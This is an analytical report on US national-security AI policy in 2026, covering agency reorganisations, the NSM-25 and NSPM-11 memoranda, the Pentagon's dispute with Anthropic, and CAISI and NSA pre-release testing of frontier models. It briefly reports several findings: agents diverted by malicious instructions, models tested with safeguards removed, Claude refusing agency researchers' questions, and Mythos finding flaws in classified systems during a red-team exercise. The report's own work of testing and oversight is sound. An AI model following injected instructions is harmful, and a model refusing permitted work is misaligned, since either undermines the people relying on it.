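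Three years is too long to wait for software, so the CIA had good reason to change. But it is unclear from the speech whether the six months include the security assessment. If they don't, and the assessment still takes nine months, the total is fifteen months. If they do, the agency has to fit the assessment into a fraction of its former time. It could do that by removing idle weeks between steps or by checking less, but checking less would make the assessment less thorough. The figure of 400 doesn't resolve this either, because it covers all kinds of technology and doesn't show how many of the purchases work well.

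The CIA's Office of Corporate Partnerships now gives companies a single point of contact. Ratcliffe admitted that the agency hadn't always been easy to work with, partly because it coordinated its approaches to companies badly. FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* says the office has already engaged SpaceX, Amazon, Google and Dell. But in the CIA's text, Ratcliffe says he invited the leaders of those companies early in his tenure, so the contacts may be older than the office. A single point of contact should help small firms most, since large companies like Amazon already know whom to contact.

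The CIA also turned its Directorate of Digital Innovation into a Directorate of Mission Systems. The new directorate keeps cyber security, data and infrastructure, but no longer handles offensive hacking or the collection of public information. Offensive hacking now belongs to the Center for Cyber Intelligence, which the agency raised to a mission centre. This gives the cyber security staff a clearer job, but puts them further from the offensive hackers. The NSA, by contrast, tried to bring the two groups together in its NSA21 reorganisation.

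Ratcliffe argued that the CIA can't wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because "it doesn't exist". The agency would instead "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". He is right that every approach carries some risk, and waiting is also risky if an adversary gets better tools first. But few people who ask for more testing expect it to remove all risk. They want to know how large the risk is, and the CIA needs to know that too in order to judge which risks are smart.

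Correcting a mistake also depends on noticing it. A purchasing officer will quickly find out that a new program keeps crashing, but an analyst may not learn for years that a model misread an intercepted message, and in some cases nobody will ever find out. Ratcliffe's approach therefore suits office software better than intelligence judgements. He also compared the capabilities of frontier models to "digital nuclear weapons", which fits poorly with his argument against waiting, since governments put nuclear weapons under more checks than almost anything else they own.

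At the same conference, AWS, which already supplies the CIA with cloud computing, announced up to $1 billion in credits for intelligence agencies that move work onto its systems. Amazon says the CIA will look to use them. The credits concern cloud computing, not AI models, but an agency that wants to avoid depending on a single company should consider how hard it would be to move the work back.

### A framework for all the intelligence agencies

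Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported that in March 2026 ODNI was developing a policy framework and standards to speed up the use of AI. ODNI's own wording, quoted in MeriTalk's *ODNI Claims Progress in Largest-Ever IC Tech Modernization*, is a little narrower. It refers to AI "for cybersecurity and other critical technology", so the framework may give less coverage to other uses, such as drafting reports for analysts.

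It is unclear what came of the framework. ExecutiveGov's *Inside ODNI's Push to Modernize IC Technology*, written ahead of a conference in September 2026, still described it as work in progress, but relied on the Defense One report from March. Jay Clayton has since replaced Tulsi Gabbard, who ran ODNI when the work began. According to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), in October he took on the White House's AI portfolio, which also covers domestic technology and economic policy. Clayton has more power than Gabbard had to push a common framework through, but he probably has less time to do it.

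ODNI was building on an earlier directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, which requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to make the agencies' AI systems work with those of the Defense Department and other partners. It also calls reducing unintended bias "critical to accelerating and increasing adoption". The link to adoption makes sense, because analysts won't rely for long on a tool that keeps making the same mistake about the same group of people. The directive is on ODNI's archive site, so it may no longer be in force.

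The March announcement also said, less prominently, that ODNI was creating a shared repository of cyber security authorisations and encouraging agencies to accept each other's. This might speed up adoption more than the framework. If the CIA had already approved a translation tool, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) could reuse the security review and save months, though it would still need to test the translations itself.

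In 2026 the DIA began a 90-day sprint to build its first agency-wide AI platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*. The agency is adopting the Model Context Protocol, the standard whose weak protections the NSA described in May. Kinney, the DIA's chief AI officer, plans to try agents on older data before giving them tasks for specific missions. This is a good precaution because the agency can often check answers about older data against what it already knows.

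In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel set up by Congress, called for the intelligence community to be "AI-ready" by 2025, meaning roughly that staff would have basic digital skills and the infrastructure to use AI throughout their work. The CIA could claim some progress by then, with its 300 projects. But the community as a whole seems to have missed the target, since in 2026 the DIA was still building its first agency-wide platform and ODNI was still working on common standards. The commission had set the same date for the Pentagon, which launched GenAI.mil in December 2025.

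Even an agency that is ready for AI, with trained staff and good infrastructure, can get little from its tools. Two agencies have begun to examine the tools. The FBI has 139 uses of AI, and an internal review board assesses the risk of each. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, has a task force that evaluates the return on its AI systems and looks for duplicates. Outsiders would learn more from the task force's findings than from another count of users or projects, especially if the findings included the systems that the agency decided to switch off.

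## The US presidential memoranda of 2024 and 2026

Two US presidents have told the security agencies how to weigh speed against assurance. Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024, and his administration issued a companion framework with detailed rules. Donald Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026, when he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11).

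Both presidents wanted the agencies to adopt AI quickly. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden warned that the country could lose ground to its rivals unless the government acted with "responsible speed". He ordered work on faster purchasing and divided the testing of frontier models between the Commerce Department and the security agencies.

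The two presidents differed more on rules. Biden listed uses for agencies to avoid and checks for them to carry out. Trump set out principles and told officials to write most of the rules within four months.

### What the 2024 framework prohibited and required

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) covered AI in national security systems. Agencies could not use it to

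- profile or track people solely because they exercised their legal rights, such as free speech
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, sex, religion or similar traits
- infer a person's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason
- infer someone's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone
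- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained people in charge
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- issue intelligence reports based only on AI without warning the reader
- remove people from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

This list is less strict than it looks. Two items ban only what was already unlawful, and the items on casualty estimates and intelligence reports allow the use if the agency meets a condition. But the items on immigration and nuclear weapons were clear limits that an official under pressure to go further could point to.

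Below the prohibited uses came "high-impact" ones, where the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create serious risks to national security, rights or safety. The framework presumed that a use was high-impact if AI controlled or strongly influenced

- real-time tracking of people by biometrics alone, for military or police action
- the labelling of someone as a suspected terrorist or insider threat, where this could affect their liberty or job
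- decisions about immigration status
- work with sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material
- malicious software that rewrites code without human oversight and could spread or do damage
- finished intelligence analysis that AI produces alone.

Some uses from the rules for civilian agencies also counted if they took place in the United States or affected Americans.

Suppose an agency wanted its message sorter to mark senders as suspected terrorists as well as rank their messages. From April 2025, it would first have had to

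1. write down what the new function is for, how it could fail and why it is better than the alternatives
2. check where the training messages came from and whether they cover the range of messages that the sorter will meet
3. test it in realistic conditions
4. get an evaluation from someone outside the development team, as far as practicable
5. look for large differences in accuracy between groups of people
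6. train the analysts in its limits and guard against them trusting it too much
7. decide who is accountable, and give staff a way to report problems.

After launch, the agency had to keep monitoring the sorter and have people review it periodically. Under the framework, the agency should not use a system that failed its tests or whose benefits did not clearly outweigh the remaining risks.

AI that affected government staff, for example in hiring, promotion or medical diagnosis, needed extra safeguards. Agencies had to tell people when AI had informed a decision against them and, where practicable, let them appeal to a human.

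An agency could avoid most of these checks with a waiver. The AGORA database reproduces the waiver rules in its copy of the framework, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). An agency's chief AI officer could waive a check for up to a year, and then renew the waiver, if the check would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". These terms were generous, but the officer had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days, and the Pentagon and ODNI had to publish the total number every year.

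The framework was still formally in force in April 2026, when the CIA's deputy director announced the agency's first AI-generated intelligence report. If nobody at the CIA contributed to the report, as some accounts suggest, the agency should have carried out the high-impact checks and warned readers. It is unclear whether the agency did either.

### The four pillars of NSPM-11

Trump organised his policy around four "pillars". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents them as a way to get the best AI to soldiers and intelligence officers while ensuring responsible use.

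**Adoption** means finding tasks where AI can help, removing unnecessary barriers and making frontier models available to national security staff "without delay". **Adaptation** means using commercial or open-source technology from a range of suppliers. Agencies may build or customise their own technology where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable.

**Assurance** requires agencies to test their systems and to make sure that these are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines all four terms, and the message sorter shows how they differ:

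| Property | Definition in NSPM-11, in short | For the message sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | It ranks ordinary messages correctly, day after day |
| Robustness | It keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones it was not meant for | It copes with a bad line or a rare dialect |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue set objectives | Engineers can make it look for smuggling instead of terrorism |
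| Controllability | People can monitor it and take corrective action | Analysts notice that it ranks badly and go back to the previous version |

These definitions are useful but have no thresholds. One agency could call the sorter reliable at 90% accuracy, while another might insist on 99%. The definition of steerability also leaves open who sets the objectives, which matters if a company has trained its model to refuse certain requests.

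Biden's memorandum defined both AI security and AI safety. Trump's defines only AI security and never uses the word "safety", but it keeps some of the substance under other names. Robustness would cover an AI sorter's trouble with rare dialects, and the definition of incident response includes malfunctions that no attacker caused.

The assurance pillar also has a new rule requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company or adversary can stop them from using an AI system, disable it or degrade it. No one may materially modify the system without the government's knowledge and approval. Otherwise, if the sorter ran on a supplier's servers, the supplier could switch it off during a crisis.

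The rule could also delay repairs. Suppose the supplier discovers on a Friday night that attackers can hide messages from the sorter. It can send a fix to its commercial customers at once, but if the fix counts as a material change, the agency has to approve it first. A careful agency would want to examine updates anyway, since a bad one can do as much damage as an attack. The agency would need someone on call who can judge them.

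The last pillar, accountability, forbids agencies from using AI for censorship, ideological bias, or "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for respecting civil liberties.

To enforce the pillars, Trump required agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. An agency head can waive this requirement for up to a year and must report the waiver to the White House within 30 days. Under Biden, waivers instead excused an agency from a check on its AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the pillars to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

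### What was due by October 2026

NSPM-11 gave officials either 90 or 120 days for each of eleven tasks:

| Due | Task | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons | Defence secretary |
| 3 September | Issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and White House budget office |
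| 3 September | Issue a classified annex | Not named |
| 3 September | Plan access to computing power, including an AI test range | President's science adviser and budget office |
| 3 October | Change purchasing so that new models from several suppliers arrive faster | Pentagon, ODNI and agencies with intelligence units |
| 3 October | Form partnerships with companies to protect advanced AI from theft | Pentagon, Energy Department, ODNI, and the NSA through its AI Security Center |
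| 3 October | Start exchanging data and models between agencies | Pentagon, Energy Department, ODNI and NSA |
| 3 October | Start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Office of Personnel Management |
| 3 October | Develop and introduce an AI curriculum for staff | ODNI and Pentagon |
| 3 October | Write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | ODNI, Pentagon and NSA |
| 3 October | Submit standard methods for testing AI | Pentagon, through the NSA, and ODNI |

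Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded the old rules immediately, but their replacement was not due for three months and the testing methods were not due for four. In the meantime, agencies could perhaps rely on the internal guidance that Biden had told them to write, but it is unclear whether that guidance survived, because NSPM-11 also rescinded guidance "associated" with Biden's memorandum.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update to its weapons directive. Trump ordered the Department of Defense to replace its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which aims to make failures in autonomous weapons less likely and less harmful. Crowell & Moring thought the update could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for a more modest revision and wrote that people cannot agree on what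 "autonomous weapons" means. That disagreement might explain a delay, though the Pentagon could also have finished the update without releasing it.

For most of the other tasks, the agencies could meet the deadline without the public noticing, so silence would be weak evidence that they had missed it. The annex is secret, and the joint strategy and testing methods go to White House officials for review before anyone publishes them.

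Some published work fits the memorandum's aims. The NSA's September warning about distillation deals with the kind of theft that the partnerships are meant to prevent, although a public warning is not a partnership. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reported that new Pentagon software rules took effect on 8 September. Developers may use AI to write code faster, but they must treat the result as unverified and test it about as rigorously as human-written code. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. MeriTalk does not connect these rules to NSPM-11, and the Pentagon may well have written them without the memorandum.

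### Did Trump remove the guardrails?

Four days after Trump signed the 2026 memorandum, the privacy group EPIC published *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), which accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the memorandum as a modernisation of defence and intelligence.

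In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change. In the same piece, Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's Chief Responsible AI Officer in 2024, says agencies must deliver both speed and safeguards.

EPIC is right that the text has lost the nine prohibitions, the high-impact uses, the stop rule and the published count of waivers. NSPM-11 contains no direct equivalent. For example, it doesn't ban letting AI make the final decision in an asylum case. However, the Constitution and privacy law still forbid some of what was on Biden's list. The new governance policy is also supposed to follow the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, and the classified annex could contain further limits. EPIC's charge was well founded in June, but it was made before any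 of these documents were due and may need revising in December.

Horowitz has a good case if one compares the two presidents' aims, since both wanted faster purchasing, more technical staff, tested systems and a strong role for the NSA in securing them. The shift that Small Wars Journal described is therefore easy to overstate. Continuity is easier to see in the Pentagon than in the intelligence agencies, because both memoranda left autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09, whereas most of Biden's prohibitions concerned surveillance, immigration and intelligence reports. Intelligence work therefore lost more written limits than drone design did.

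Nguyen's reading fits the wording, since both adoption and assurance are mandatory, but the two can conflict. Suppose a company releases a much better translation model, and the agency's testers need six weeks to examine it. The adoption pillar calls for using the model without delay, while the assurance pillar calls for rigorous tests. Under the 2024 framework, the tests came first if the use was high-impact. NSPM-11 has no such rule, so the decision probably falls to the agency head, whom the president has just told to move quickly.

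A report from October 2026 gives some idea of how assurance works in practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six had found risks in using their systems in real operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Without monitoring, a system has little controllability in NSPM-11's sense.

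Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but the staffing figures are harder to dismiss. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but only three of the posts were filled in February 2026, and the GAO thought the department was unlikely to fill the rest. Trump's NSPM-11 came four months later, so it can't have caused the shortage, and Biden's stricter rules evidently hadn't prevented it.

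### The dispute with Anthropic

Three months before Trump signed NSPM-11, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and a government version called ClaudeGov. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to lift its two contractual limits, on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic* reports that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon's demand to lift limits on their use doesn't alone prove this, since a buyer may object to a limit without planning to cross it.

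On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The designation lets the government stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for it. The government has traditionally used such powers against hostile or compromised suppliers, such as a company that might leave a back door for a foreign state. Anthropic sued in two courts, and they reached opposite results:

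| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To retaliate against Anthropic for speaking out | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
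| Result | Designation struck down, with a permanent injunction | Designation upheld by two judges to one |

The difference in wording between the two statutes explains much of the split between the courts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) points out that the appeals court did not reject the California judge's reasoning about Section 3252. The appeals court held that FASCSA is broader and does not require a supplier to intend harm. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA does require intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The courts did disagree on Anthropic's free-speech claim, because they drew different conclusions about the Pentagon's motive from the same events.

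#### The government's case

Commanders need to know that a tool will work when lives depend on it. Steptoe reports that the government gave the appeals court two examples to explain why it doubted that Claude would. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. If something similar happened during a battle, soldiers could die while officials argued with the supplier about a contract.

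The government can also reasonably argue, on democratic grounds, that elected leaders should decide on lawful uses. Voters can remove a president, and courts and Congress can restrain the Pentagon, but none of them chose Anthropic's managers. A promise from Anthropic never to interfere with a deployed model would not fully answer this argument, because the company's training has already shaped what the model will refuse. The appeals court accepted that training alone could constrain the Pentagon's operations, and found that the Pentagon had shown there was no milder way to deal with the risk.

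The evidence had weaknesses. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate ClaudeGov after deployment. But the judges only had to decide whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and they deferred to him on unclear points of law because national security was involved.

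#### Anthropic's case

Anthropic stated its restrictions openly, unlike a saboteur, who hides what a product will do. The Pentagon knew about the restrictions and could have bought another company's model. The designation went much further than declining to buy, because it also affected contractors who were content with Claude. The California judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). If the government can punish a supplier for criticising its policy, other suppliers will learn not to disclose what their models can't do.

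The limits themselves are also defensible. A ban on unlawful surveillance, like the one in NSPM-11, does not cover surveillance that is lawful only because the law is out of date. If an agency bought location data that phone apps had collected on millions of Americans, a human team could follow a few hundred of them, but a model could write a daily summary of everyone's movements. The law might treat both the same way, although the second is far more intrusive. As for weapons, the company that trained a model may know better than its customers where it fails, and a mistake by a fully autonomous weapon can kill someone before anyone can correct it.

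The government and Anthropic are partly addressing different questions. The government's strongest argument is that it should not depend on Claude in combat, while Anthropic's is that refusing a contract term should not make a company a security risk. Neither court had to decide whether the two limits were good policy.

#### Where the case stands

The appeals court delayed its judgment for seven days so that Anthropic could ask all of the court's judges to rehear the case. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by 13 November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The FASCSA designation remains in force in the meantime, and the California injunction still blocks the other designation.

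This is confusing for contractors. According to Mondaq's article, they must remove Anthropic's products only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. But National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises defence contractors to treat the order as an active requirement. It also warns that the government could now use the law against other American companies whose restrictions interfere with its operations.

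NSPM-11 names no company, but its rule on suppliers looks like a response to this dispute. It is unclear whether a limit such as Anthropic's would break that rule. The text forbids a company to have the "capability" to prevent the use of a system, which suggests a technical switch, but a clause that forbids a use could arguably count too. An agency that drops a supplier over such a clause might still need the supplier's help, for example to learn about newly discovered attacks on the supplier's models. The memorandum's temporary exceptions allow for this, since they can cover testing and the sharing of threat intelligence.

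## Testing frontier models in the United States: the NSA and the Commerce Department

President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 split the testing of frontier models among several parts of the government. The US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's civilian body that later became CAISI, was the main point of contact for companies and arranged voluntary tests before and after release. The NSA's AI Security Center had to develop classified tests of whether a model could help someone attack computer systems. The Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, tested for nuclear and radiological risks.

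The division of testing mostly depended on who was allowed to know what. A tester has to know how a nuclear bomb works to judge whether a model's description of one is correct, and few people outside the Energy Department's laboratories are allowed to know that. But most of the knowledge relevant to cyber attacks is public, so both the institute and the NSA could test a model's hacking skills, and it was less obvious which should lead.

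In November 2024 the institute set up and chaired the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several departments who could test models together. The group still existed in May 2026, when NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reported that evaluators from across government could join CAISI's assessments through it. This suited companies because they could deal with one civilian office, which would bring in weapons scientists or NSA hackers when it needed them.

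### How CAISI tests models

The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. The Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented this as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". But according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, CAISI went on evaluating frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned it to lead assessments related to national security.

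In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated the agreements they had made in 2024. CAISI could then test unreleased models from all five companies, though only because each had volunteered.

Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Suppose a tester asks the normal version how to make a nerve agent, and it refuses. This shows that the safeguards work for that question, but not whether the model could give a correct answer. If the safeguards are removed and the model answers, a chemist can judge whether the method would work. If it would, the public depends entirely on the safeguards for protection, and CAISI knows to test those hardest.

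By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but it has published only a few. In September 2025 it published one on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. This finding is useful to anyone choosing a model for an agent that reads email. But an American agency had little reason to withhold it, so its publication is weaker evidence of CAISI's independence than an unflattering report on an American model would be.

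CAISI has never had the resources of the companies it tests. In *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026), Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that the centre had less staff and computing power than large technology companies, and that the new partnerships might help by bringing in more resources. She is probably right, but CAISI would then depend on help from the companies whose models it tests.

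### The executive order of June 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and offered it only to approved organisations, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. By early May the White House was reportedly considering a mandatory review of new models before release. The eventual order was much milder. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May, but the White House postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the version he signed privately on 2 June cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30.

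Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a voluntary testing programme. Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Under the order, it could go through the following steps:

1. The company asks the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The agencies measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark, and the NSA director decides.
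2. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
3. The company and the government choose "trusted partners", such as a bank or a power company, which get the model early so that they can find and repair flaws in their own systems.
4. The company releases the model to everyone else when it chooses.

The government's 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) instead places it just before the public release, which would give the partners no early access if the government used all 30 days.

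The benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone grow a dangerous virus would fall below the threshold, so the order would not require further tests. CAISI's agreements cover that risk, so a company that takes part in only one of the programmes could miss an important test.

The order specifies little about what should follow a worrying result. A high score makes a model "covered", which triggers the early access, but the order gives no official the power to delay the model's release. It also states that nothing in the section authorises a licensing or approval requirement. Congressman Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, criticised the order for leaving companies free to release powerful models.

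In practice, the government could still ask the company to wait, or warn the makers of vulnerable software. The order also set up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to check software flaws that AI discovers and coordinate the repairs. The clearinghouse may prove more valuable than the tests, because thirty days is long enough to learn that a model can break into hospital computers, but hospitals often need months to replace them.

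Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the programme "voluntary in form" but notes the substantial machinery behind it, including NSA-run benchmarks. The firm also considers the order the administration's first direct involvement in testing models before release, but this overlooks CAISI's new agreements, announced four weeks earlier.

The two programmes now exist side by side:

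| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Who takes part | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | Any developer that volunteers a suitable model |
| What the tests cover | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Hacking ability |
| When the government gets access | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners do |
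| Who sees the results | CAISI and the developer, and sometimes the public | Government agencies, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The Commerce Department has a small part in the new programme. The lead agencies had to consult it, through the director of NIST, while they designed the tests. But the NSA director decides whether a model is covered, and for that decision the order names the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and the Pentagon as consultees, but not Commerce. In 2024 the civilian institute brought in the NSA for cyber tests, whereas the order lets the NSA make this decision without consulting the civilian testers.

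### A framework that nobody outside can read

The White House finished the framework by 3 August, roughly on time. An official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details of the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. Although the framework itself is unclassified, the White House had not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

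There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If the tasks were public, developers could train their models on them, on purpose or by accident, and the scores would mean little. Publishing the tasks might also reveal flaws in real government systems. These reasons apply much less to the framework, which presumably covers things like who signs what and who may see the model. Three companies have seen a draft of the framework, so a smaller rival that wants to take part is at a disadvantage.

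In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch errors. The threshold could easily be too low, which would have the NSA spend its time on harmless models, or too high, which would let a dangerous model reach the public without being properly examined.

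The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have the secure buildings and the staff. They don't depend on money from AI companies, but the Defense Department pays for much of their work, so a centre might hesitate to tell an important customer that its benchmark is bad. Even so, a review by a second group of experts with access to the secret tests would be clearly better than no review.

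The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order gives none. A rural hospital that wants early access can't tell whether it qualifies. A bank that got the model a month before its competitors would have an advantage, and nobody could check why the government chose that bank.

### "Access to all the models"

On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an event in Bethesda, Maryland, that the agency wanted "access to all the models" on the market (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026; more context in ExecutiveGov, *Tim Kosiba*, 2026). Kosiba said the NSA was in talks with several companies to carry out the voluntary testing programme. He did not name them or confirm that any had let the agency see an unreleased model.

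Open-weight models are an exception to "all". Earlier in August the White House had told leading developers that it would leave these models out of the programme. Anyone can download and alter them, so the NSA can test them after release without asking. But an early test would be especially useful for these models, because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them, in the way a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. The White House may have reasoned that including them would burden only American developers, since Chinese ones were unlikely to volunteer.

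Kosiba also said the pace of improvement was pushing the NSA to acquire and use AI faster, which goes beyond testing it. The access could mean using a model on the company's servers, running it inside a government network, or having it attack classified networks to find weak points. A company might gladly lend its model for a safety test but object if the NSA kept it to break into foreign networks. The order requires terms on confidentiality and use, so the unpublished framework may settle which uses are allowed.

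The NSA was already working on the second of these. After Mythos appeared, General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, set up a task force to assess how commercial models could run safely on the most highly classified networks. *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, The Decoder's account of a Politico report based on three anonymous sources, says that a Cyber Command officer leads the task force and the AI Security Center supplies most of the technical expertise. The same specialists may therefore be helping both to judge how dangerous a model is and to put it into service. They would learn a lot from doing both, but a damaging test result could delay their own project.

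Kosiba promised that people would "double-, triple-check" the models' output to make sure the agency complied with the law. That safeguard applies to the NSA's use of AI and doesn't cover what happens to a model that a company has lent to the agency.

### Mythos and the classified systems

The best-known result of government testing comes from a remark by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. He told a hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He said General Rudd had told him this.

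This is Warner's account of what Rudd told him. Nobody has confirmed it in full, and the NSA declined to comment. Warner was speaking at a Senate Banking Committee hearing, *AI and the American Dream* (2026). The four witnesses came from a trade association and three research or policy institutes, and could not have known what had happened on classified networks. Warner was also arguing that the government should require testing before release, so he had reason to pick a striking example.

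Twelve days later, an anonymous US official gave a more modest account. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reports that Anthropic and intelligence agencies ran the tests together under Project Glasswing, the company's scheme that lets selected organisations use Mythos to find and fix flaws. The official said that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly.

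The two accounts differ greatly. If Mythos notices that a server runs an old program with a known flaw, it has found a vulnerability. To break in, it would also have to reach that server, exploit the flaw and get past any other protections on the data. A classified network is usually cut off from the internet, so a real attacker might not be able to reach the server. An NSA team testing its own network could start inside it.

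Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, later wrote that "it would be a mistake to read that literally". He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and said he should have added caveats. By then, people on social media had turned the quotation into a claim that AI had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that the incident was an exercise in which the agency reportedly used Mythos to attack its own networks.

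It is unclear which version the testers used. Mythos Preview is more likely, because Project Glasswing began with it in April and Anthropic announced the newer Mythos 5 only two days before Warner spoke.

To judge what Mythos did, an outsider would need to know at least

- whether it started inside the network, and with whose password
- what other tools it had and how much human experts helped
- how many systems it attacked, and what the testers counted as a success
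- how long a good human team would have taken under the same conditions.

The last item may matter most. Mythos made a familiar attack faster if human testers usually get into these systems within a few weeks, but it did something new if they usually fail. Warner's comparison with "weeks" suggests that it made a familiar attack faster. That would still be alarming, because a hostile intelligence service could then attack hundreds of systems with the staff it now needs for a few.

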